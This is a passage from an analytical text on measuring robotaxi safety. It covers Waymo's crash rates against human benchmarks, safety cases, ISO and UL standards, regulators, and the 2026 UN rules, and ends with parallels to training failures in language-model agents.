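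Engineers can also base test scenarios on real fatal crashes. Waymo reconstructed such crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

The 82% is the more informative result, because the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. In the other role, software avoids many crashes just by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights, which the human driver had failed to do. Because both results are based on human crashes, neither covers crashes that people rarely cause, such as one in which the car pulls over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

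Some crashes are unavoidable for any driver, so Waymo also compares its software with a model of a good human driver. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", and represents someone who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger. For a given conflict, a model of this kind predicts when the driver would react and how hard they would brake. The speed at impact is then

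√(v² − 2a(d − vt))

where v is the initial speed, a the braking, d the distance to the obstacle and t the reaction time. If a child appears 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared hits the child at about 15 mph. Software that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard stops about four metres short. (These are illustrative values, not Waymo's.)

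Comparing a car with a model of an attentive driver is stricter than comparing it with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. But the result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time, and the model covers only what happens after a conflict begins. A careful person may slow down near a school before any child appears. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, mention an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A reaction model could estimate whether an attentive driver would have braked sooner, but not whether the car should already have been going more slowly.

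Waymo models a driver who is sober and watching the right part of the road. It has not calculated a crash rate for that driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

### Removing the safety driver

Companies usually begin on public roads with a trained supervisor in the car, then remove the supervisor in a small area, and then expand. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco it grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

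Starting small limits how much harm a hidden fault can do, but provides very little evidence about safety. If a fleet drives 74,000 miles without an injury crash, its true injury-crash rate could still be as high as 40 per million miles, at 95% confidence, which is about 30 times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated for Phoenix. The decision to remove the supervisor therefore has to be based mainly on simulation, track tests and supervised driving.

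Each stage also provides evidence only about the roads it covers. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways from 2021 to 2024, so their driving in those years could not show how they would behave at a closed freeway lane.

Supervised miles are hard to interpret because the supervisor prevents some of the crashes. After an intervention, engineers can simulate what the car would have done by itself. California took a simpler approach and required companies to file yearly reports of their disengagements, the occasions when the software handed back control or the supervisor took over for safety. The press ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

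Two companies with identical software could report very different numbers of miles per disengagement. Suppose company A tells its supervisors to take over whenever they have any doubt, and they do so 20 times in 10,000 miles. Company B tells its supervisors to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over twice in the same distance. A scores 500 miles per disengagement and B scores 5,000, although B has exposed the public to more danger. A company could also raise its score by driving on quiet suburban roads, putting off tests of difficult manoeuvres, or classifying a takeover as unrelated to safety. These practices are a form of reward hacking by an organisation rather than a network. Disengagements also can't be counted once the car drives without a supervisor, which is when the public most needs a measure of its safety.

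### Waymo's record against human drivers

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires operators of automated cars to report their crashes. Waymo uses these reports and its own mileage to calculate its crash rates, then compares them with the rates of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same counties. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

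The table covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes all crashes, whoever was at fault. The approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
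| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. They had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, 88 against 169, because a car has little control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind.

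In the latest peer-reviewed paper to use this method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles. They divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

Waymo employees wrote that paper, but others have since reached similar conclusions. In a preprint of July 2026, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the report of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Only 22% of all companies' crashes met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a reduction of 68%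 (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the reduction was 81% (68% to 89%).

The crash totals are more reliable than the breakdowns by crash type. The finding that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did is based on two crashes. The estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this estimate is based on three crashes and is compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate.

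Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than drivers in general. Against drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

### How far the benchmark can move

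Waymo and the IIHS agree that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but their estimates of the human rate differ widely. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| | Human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, Waymo's figures | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| San Francisco, IIHS figures | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% |
| Phoenix, Waymo's figures | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
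| Phoenix, IIHS figures | 1.33 | 0.25 | 81% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times as high as the IIHS estimate by Teoh and colleagues. The two cover different years, but most of the gap probably comes from the method. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and gives extra weight to the busy districts where it drives, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and made neither adjustment. When they counted all reportable crashes, they found that Waymo's rate in San Francisco was only 35% lower than the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain why the reduction was so small.

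Waymo's cars have a lower injury rate than human drivers even without the allowance for unreported injuries. Removing the allowance lowers the overall human rate Waymo uses for comparison from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's estimated reduction from 82% to about 74%. Waymo has a similar advantage in airbag deployments, which require no such allowance.

Critics also object that Waymo drives on easier roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to its use of "pre-mapped urban roads". Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Leaving freeways out of the human figures and weighting those figures by location addresses much of this objection, but not all of it. Neither study could adjust for the time of day, because public traffic counts do not record it. The results also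 provide no evidence about safety in snow, and very little about safety on freeways.

Reporting rules make Waymo look less safe in some comparisons with human drivers. Until June 2025 companies had to report any physical contact, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Towing is also a poor measure of how serious a crash was, because operators often tow a car with little damage when it can no longer drive itself. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

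Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better because they have no occupants to be hurt. Nearly half of its driverless cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. For occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in deployments is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This answers the objection well for the overall crash rate, but empty cars probably still lower the exact injury figures somewhat.

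Being safer than the average driver may also be too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a system "safe", because the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. The insurance comparison with newer cars uses a somewhat stricter benchmark, but that benchmark also includes drunk drivers.

### What is known about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but says this is not yet enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

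Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because a crash between two vehicles counts once for each driver.) At that rate, they would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as the human drivers would also have had none one time in three.

Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo would need to have at most one to show an improvement with 95% confidence, and its count would include crashes in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo car. The fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since both tend to come from violent collisions. However, a rare fault that could kill several people at once would not show up in the injury figures until it caused a crash.

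### Tesla and the Chinese operators

A comparison of this quality is possible only for Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore have crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis and Zoox but cannot calculate their crash rates.

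Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes for cars using Full Self-Driving under supervision. These figures measure the software and an attentive owner together, so they cannot show how the software would perform alone. Comparing them with the national average also means comparing fairly new cars with much older ones.

Chinese operators such as Baidu and Pony.ai announce how many rides they have given and how far their cars have driven. But China has no public counterpart to NHTSA's crash files, so the public lacks the crash data to compare with that mileage.

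Jang's method doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two are equally common. The result was similar when Waymo was excluded, though with a much wider margin of error. The mix of crash types cannot show whether a company's cars crash often, and most of the driverless crashes outside Waymo's fleet involved Cruise cars, so the study provides little evidence about Tesla.

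### Few injuries and many violations

A low injury rate is compatible with repeated violations such as passing stopped school buses. The injuries that come from breaking one particular rule are

injuries per mile = encounters per mile × share of encounters with a violation × chance that a violation injures someone

Suppose that a car meets a stopped school bus 50 times in a million miles, illegally passes one in ten, and injures a child in one of every 10,000 violations. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would commit about 1,350 violations and could expect 0.14 injuries. Its overall injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.6705 per million miles, far too little for any of these studies to detect. If the cars passed every single bus, the rate would still be only 0.675. (Apart from the mileage and the 0.67, the numbers are invented.)

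In a crash total, better performance in common situations can easily outweigh a fault in less common ones. Waymo's cars avoid hundreds of injuries at junctions, and the total includes that reduction but doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. Children getting off buses and workers behind cones could face more danger than before even as the average risk falls.

All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas human drivers may pass a bus illegally for different reasons, such as a phone call or impatience. This repetition makes the fault easier to find, provided that the company uses its recordings to count violations per encounter as well as crashes per mile.

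## Safety cases, standards and regulators

A company has to decide whether to release new driving software before that software has a crash record. Simulations, track tests and miles driven on older versions help with the decision, but none is enough to settle it. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Several driverless-car companies write safety cases, and the first worldwide rules for driverless cars, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require them.

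### From a reactor fire to robotaxis

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to British industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

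After the Piper Alpha disaster, the operator of each North Sea platform had to work out what could go wrong on that platform and convince a regulator that it had the risks under control, as well as follow a list of rules. Wilkinson, who regulated offshore platforms for ten years, writes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rules alone were not enough because platforms differed so much and their technology changed so quickly. The same reasoning applies to learned driving systems, since no inspector can check a trained network's weights against a rule.

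*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the car stops at red lights". Evidence is facts that people can trust, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to neglect. A thousand correct stops in a simulator support the claim about red lights only if the simulated lights resemble real ones.

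### A small case for a driverless taxi

If a company wanted to run driverless taxis in one district of a city, the top claim of its safety case would be that the taxi is acceptably safe for carrying passengers on the district's streets with nobody at the wheel.

The company first has to define its terms. "The taxi" means one vehicle model with one version of the software. "Acceptably safe" means that it has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets, obeys traffic law at least as well as a careful driver, and has no known serious hazard left untreated. The operational design domain is mapped streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, by day or night, in dry weather or light rain. It excludes freeways, snow and fog.

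| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays within its operational design domain | Tests in which heavy rain begins during a trip and the car has to park | A forecast can be wrong for a single street |
| It avoids collisions when other people make mistakes | 5,000 simulated conflicts, compared with a model of an attentive driver | Simulated pedestrians may not move like real ones |
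| It obeys traffic law, including rules that rarely apply | Tests of each rule, and violations per encounter on supervised drives | The drives included few school buses |
| It stops safely if a part fails | Tests in which engineers disconnect sensors, computers and brakes | Parts can fail in combinations nobody has tried |
| It does no further harm after a collision | 500 simulated collisions, all with a correct response | The simulator may leave out some kinds of collision |
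| Staff notice and handle problems after launch | Drills with remote staff and the fire service | Staff know that a drill is coming |

Now suppose a reviewer replays the 500 collisions and notices that the pedestrian always ends up in front of the car or beside it, where the cameras can see them. In none of the simulations is anyone trapped underneath. The 500 successes therefore provide no evidence about a trapped person, whom the car might kill by pulling over. Safety engineers call such a finding a defeater. It defeats the fifth sub-claim and therefore the top claim, however strong the other evidence is. The company has to change the car, perhaps by keeping it still until a remote agent has looked underneath, and then test the change. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

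When one of its cars crashed in October 2023, Cruise had published descriptions of its safety work but not a full safety case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its engineers had not considered that a person might be under the car, or had considered this and trusted the software to detect it.

### Narrowing the conditions

When a company excludes a condition from the operational design domain, its safety case has one fewer hazard to address. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo uses this when it approves new software. The company decides whether to include new conditions, such as denser fog. It also releases the software gradually, limits the miles the fleet may drive, and divides those miles among its cities. The division matters because two cities can have the same limit for rain while one reaches it far more often.

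A limit on mileage reduces the harm a hidden fault can do:

expected serious crashes = miles driven × serious crashes per mile

If engineers can rule out only rates above one serious crash per million miles, a limit of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number below 0.1 while they watch how the software performs. (These numbers are invented too.)

Excluding a condition works only if the company can predict the condition or the car can detect it in time. A company can keep its cars off freeways or take them off the road before a storm. Closed lanes are harder to exclude, because crews put out cones at short notice, and a car that fails to recognise the cones cannot detect that it has left its domain. This may have happened to some of the Waymo cars in May 2026. At Williston, only the driver could enforce Autopilot's restriction to certain highways.

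### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with malfunctions such as a short circuit or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S, up to 3), exposure (E, up to 4) and controllability (C, up to 3). A high C means that the people involved would find it hard to prevent the harm. The ratings determine how rigorously the company has to develop and test the part. The standard sets this out in a table, but for ratings of at least 1 a simple sum gives the same result:

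S + E + C = 7, 8, 9 or 10 → level A, B, C or D

Level D is the strictest. As an illustration, suppose a brake failure in city traffic has S = 3 and E = 4. If a driver could usually stop the car with the parking brake, C might be 2, which gives level C. With nobody at the wheel, C rises to 3 and the level to D, even though the brakes are the same. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) write in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that the industry was still discussing how to count the car's own ability to bring a hazard under control.

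ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design, specification or performance is inadequate. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software held back braking although no part had malfunctioned. Of the main standards, ISO 21448 comes closest to dealing with specification failures. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the risk in known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones by driving and simulation. Uber knew about jaywalking but had not prepared its software for it. Pomerleau learned that guardrails and bridges were hazardous for ALVINN only when he tested it on them.

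Nobody can list unknown hazards, but the rate at which new ones turn up gives a clue to how many remain. Waymo includes this rate in its assessment of severe risks. A common statistical estimate, known as Good–Turing, uses the hazards that engineers have met exactly once:

new kinds of hazard per hour ≈ kinds met exactly once ÷ hours driven

If 10,000 hours of driving reveal 40 kinds of hazard, 12 of them seen only once, engineers should expect a new kind after about 830 more hours. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it does not hold in a new city.

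UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers the whole safety case. It lists the topics a developer has to address, including maintenance, towing and charging, but lets the developer choose the form of the argument. It sets no maximum crash rate. A developer can address every listed topic and still draw the wrong conclusions.

Trained networks need more specific guidance. In 2021, researchers at the University of York, including Hawkins, published a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages: defining the network's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Developers produce claims and evidence at each stage. At the data stage, ALVINN's developers would have had to justify why two miles of road with a grass median represented the highways it was meant to drive. In doing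 so, they might well have noticed that the data lacked guardrails. But AMLAS cannot identify an unintended cue by itself, since someone still has to think of the feature that might be missing on another road.

### How Waymo builds its argument

The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues (2023) divide the hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

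For behavioural hazards, Waymo checks what each kind of test covers by asking five questions:

1. How severe could the harm be?
2. Did the car start the conflict or respond to someone else's mistake?
3. Does the test concern obeying the law, staying out of conflicts or avoiding a collision?
4. Is the car working normally or with a fault?
5. Does the test judge single events or averages?

Waymo's tests against NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, cover only conflicts that other people start and only cars in working order. Waymo therefore needs other methods for conflicts its own car starts. The tests also provide weaker evidence about the most severe crashes.

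For each method, Waymo has to support the sub-claims that the pass criterion is reasonable and that the evidence shows the car meets it. It writes the argument in plain language in a table with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments, rather than using the tree diagrams common in other industries.

The 2025 paper lists twelve criteria for approving a release, including cybersecurity, predicted collisions, blocked traffic and obedience to traffic law. The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board weighs the results together, without a formula. Favarò and colleagues write that a single event has blocked a release. Neither paper includes the safety case itself, and the 2025 paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can judge the method but not the result.

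Neither Waymo's criterion for traffic law nor its gradual release of the software caught the school-bus fault in time. Under the criterion, engineers turn each rule into testable requirements, and the software has to reach minimum scores in set groups of scenarios. For the most important rules, Waymo also compares the expected number of violations per mile or per encounter with a target. Waymo published the criterion in May 2025, three months before it released the software that drove past stopped school buses. The tests may have contained no scene in which the car had already stopped for the bus and then had a reason to move.

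### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who set out to argue that a car is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this objection to safety cases in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to Hawkins, she also objects that companies often treat the safety case as paperwork and write it after they finish the design, when it is too late to change much.

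The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave examined the failings of the aircraft's safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and summed them up in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The manufacturers had written the case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. It left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that caused the fire. It also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees.

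Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.

Defenders of safety cases have proposed several safeguards against bias. Hawkins wants writers to look for reasons the claims might be false at each level of the argument, and to deal with them before going on to the next. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case do not run the tests, and another employee reviews the case independently. The columns for limitations and counter-arguments serve the same purpose.

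These steps probably help, but the reviewers described by Favarò and colleagues all work for Waymo. The counter-argument column records alternatives with the reasons for rejecting them, so it contains objections the company believes it has answered. A harder standard would be to list, before testing, the findings that would defeat each claim.

Wilkinson replies to Leveson that in Britain and Australia a regulator rigorously challenges each offshore safety case. This is a stronger safeguard, but the regulator needs access to the full case and enough expertise to dispute it. Even then, some confirmation bias may remain. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a case entirely without it.

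The main alternative to safety cases is detailed technical rules. These avoid some of the bias, because the company does not choose what to prove. But as Wilkinson points out, following the rules does not prove that a system is safe either. No rule about brakes or lights would have uncovered the conflict between two priorities in Waymo's software.

### Permits, recalls and type approval

Regulators differ mainly in whether they examine a driverless car before the public meets it or act after something goes wrong.

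| Regulator | Before launch | After launch | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission issue permits | Either can suspend or restrict a permit | The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November |
| US federal government | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates and can order recalls | Waymo filed two more recalls in November |
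| European Union | A national authority approves each type of vehicle | Manufacturers report on safety, and authorities can withdraw approval | The EU supported the UN rules in June |
| Britain | The government authorises vehicles and licenses operators | Inspectors investigate, and the government can fine companies | The government aims to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in late 2027 |
| United Nations | Manufacturers show that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Manufacturers monitor and report on performance | The UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June |

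California can act quickly because a company needs state permits to operate. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and barred Waymo from freeways two days after three of its cars entered closed lanes. A 2024 state law also allows police, from July 2026, to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

US federal law does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and airbags, not driving decisions. NHTSA's main power is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it within five working days and repair it free of charge. NHTSA also collects crash reports under its 2021 Standing General Order. This system produces more public information than the others, including the explanation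 of Waymo's school-bus fault, but it usually reveals faults only after the public has been exposed to them.

The European Union relies on type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. Its 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles initially covered small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving, which is one per 250 million miles at an average of 25 mph. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence by driving alone, a fleet would need to cover about 750 million miles without a death. Manufacturers therefore have to rely largely on simulation and argument. Each member state still decides whether a company may run a taxi service with approved vehicles.

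Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind the system, not the passenger, is responsible for how the car drives. Withholding safety information from the government can be a crime, including for senior managers. This offence would address conduct like Cruise's alleged failure to tell California officials about the dragging. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026, before the full Act takes effect.

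### The UN rules of 2026

The UN rules took about ten years to draft, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted them in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Countries that apply the UN Regulation, such as EU members, Britain and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is meant for countries such as the United States, which supported it but still has to decide whether to write it into national law.

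*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes rules that require manufacturers to show that a car drives at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system that covers the car's whole life, and must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. The car must record safety data. In June 2026, UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month later.

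The rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, explained this to the forum in March, according to a session report by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This approach suits software that keeps changing, but it makes the outcome depend on the auditors. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

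### Have these measures made cars safer?

No study shows that safety cases have reduced crashes of automated cars, and the evidence from older industries is weak. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. All three work on safety cases at York, which gives their admission some weight. They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of Britain's offshore regime, which found good support for the view that safety cases had helped companies identify and control hazards. But the review dealt with perceived benefits, and major accidents are too rare to show whether the regime prevented any.

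Recalls have not reliably ended the behaviour that led to them. Waymo's vehicles committed further school-bus and freeway violations after its recalls. Waymo had completed the school-bus fix before it filed the recall, so the filing made the problem public but did not add a repair. NHTSA's investigation may have sped up the fix, though Waymo says its own engineers found the fault.

California's freeway ban almost certainly prevents some violations by taking the cars off freeways, rather than by improving their technology.

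Comparing places also does not show whether regulation made Waymo's cars safer. Arizona requires much less of driverless-car companies than California does, yet in the IIHS study Waymo's injury crash rate was slightly lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco. But the streets differ, and Waymo uses much the same software and approval process in both states, so California's requirements may also have made the company's Arizona cars safer. Cruise and Waymo operated in San Francisco in 2023 under the same agencies, with very different results, so the rules alone cannot explain Waymo's low crash rate.

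A direct test would compare crash rates before and after a new rule. With the same confidence levels as Kalra and Paddock used, the distance needed in each period is roughly

n = (λ₁ + λ₂) × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂))²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the crash rates before and after. If a rule cut Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by 20%, detecting the change would take about 415 million miles before the rule and 415 million after it, far more than the fleet had driven by June 2026. The software would also change many times over such distances, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the rule from that of better technology.

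The UN rules may offer a better opportunity, because countries will probably adopt them at different times. Researchers could then compare the same company's cars in countries with and without the rules over the same months. They would need every company's mileage as well as its crash counts.

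## Which failures recur in general-purpose models

Developers train large language models in much the same ways as driving networks. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which amounts to cloning the behavior of the people who wrote it. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on rewards, such as a point for code that passes its tests. Many models now work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found counterparts in these models to most of the driving failures, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

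### Unintended cues in broad training data

ALVINN, trained on about two miles of highway, learned to steer by the grass. General-purpose models learn from far more varied material, which may well remove many narrow cues. Training discourages a cue once the error it adds where it fails outweighs the error it saves elsewhere. If a cue fails in 1 of 100 training examples, that failure must add more than 99 times the error the cue saves on an ordinary example. If it fails in 30 of 100, each failure needs to add only about 2.3 times as much. Broad data should therefore remove cues that often fail somewhere in the data, but a cue that holds nearly everywhere can survive any amount of data.

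General-purpose models clearly still rely on some unintended cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on questions about images, using 124 different cues of this kind. (A hypothetical example is a model that calls any long object on a beach a surfboard.) Even the best models frequently relied on them. Improving performance on these questions reduced overall performance, which suggests that part of the models' ordinary accuracy comes from shortcuts. Because the benchmark was built to expose this weakness, it doesn't measure how often the cues mislead a model in everyday use.

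Unintended cues can also defeat the tools meant to catch a model's mistakes. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) planted misleading correlations of varying strength and tested methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It concludes that the correlations undermine methods based on the model's confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers, or its internal activity. This is probably because a model that follows a strong cue gives the same wrong answer confidently every time. Pomerleau's reconstruction error had a similar limitation, since it could not warn that the network relied on the grass while the grass was still there.

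The newest models, however, do very well in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how new environments behave. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A system that depended mainly on narrow cues would struggle on this test. But the result does not isolate the effect of broad pretraining, because OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning and other work. Researchers could measure that effect directly by training the same network on narrow and on broad data, then checking both versions for the same cues.

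### Small errors in long tasks

An agent's actions affect what it reads next, just as a car's steering affects what its camera sees. If a coding agent edits the wrong file early, it will soon see error messages that never appeared in an expert's run. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) explicitly link this to the drift problem in driving. They cite the same worst case, in which errors grow with the square of the task's length. They compare training methods by which model acts during training, the student or a stronger teacher, and by what feedback the student gets.

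| Method | Who acts during training | Feedback to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a teacher's runs | Teacher | The teacher's action at every step |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Usually one reward at the end |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's score for every word or part of a word |
| DAgger-style training | Both in turn, the teacher less and less | The teacher's action at every step |

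Every method except cloning trains the student in situations that its own mistakes have produced. Li and colleagues used the methods to train two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to fix faults in real software, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, the smaller model scored 27.3% and the larger 29.8% after DAgger-style training. This put DAgger-style training 3.9 and 3.6 points ahead of on-policy distillation, the next best method, a lead of just under 20 problems for each model. On a second set of 100 problems, the leads were one and three problems, too few to mean much.

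Training on a model's own outputs is the technical lesson that has carried over most clearly. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) notes that the makers of two released models, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2, use this kind of supervision. Reinforcement learning has a long history outside driving, so its use does not prove that developers learned the lesson from cars. They also have an easier job than developers of driving systems, because a half-trained agent can break copies of a program as often as necessary, while a car at that stage cannot safely practise on real roads.

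*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons why DAgger does not fit language models perfectly. An expert can usually judge a steering angle immediately, but many of an agent's actions can be judged only much later, when a test fails or the task ends. The teacher also makes mistakes, which DAgger would treat as correct labels. The paper's method, SCoRe, waits until the student finishes its run, then finds and corrects the first error and lets the student continue from there.

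On-policy distillation can also fail when the student drifts into situations that the teacher can still handle. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* let the teacher take over late in the student's runs, at the points where the two disagreed most. In every environment, the teacher did better from those points than the student had. The common explanation, that the student drifts into situations where the teacher is no longer reliable, is therefore incomplete. The weakness seems to lie in using the teacher's word-by-word scores as the training signal.

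These experiments are better evidence that the remedy works than of how fast errors grow. Agents can recover from many mistakes by reading an error message and trying again, so the quadratic worst case doesn't predict how their errors will grow, just as it didn't for cars.

### Benchmark scores and useful work

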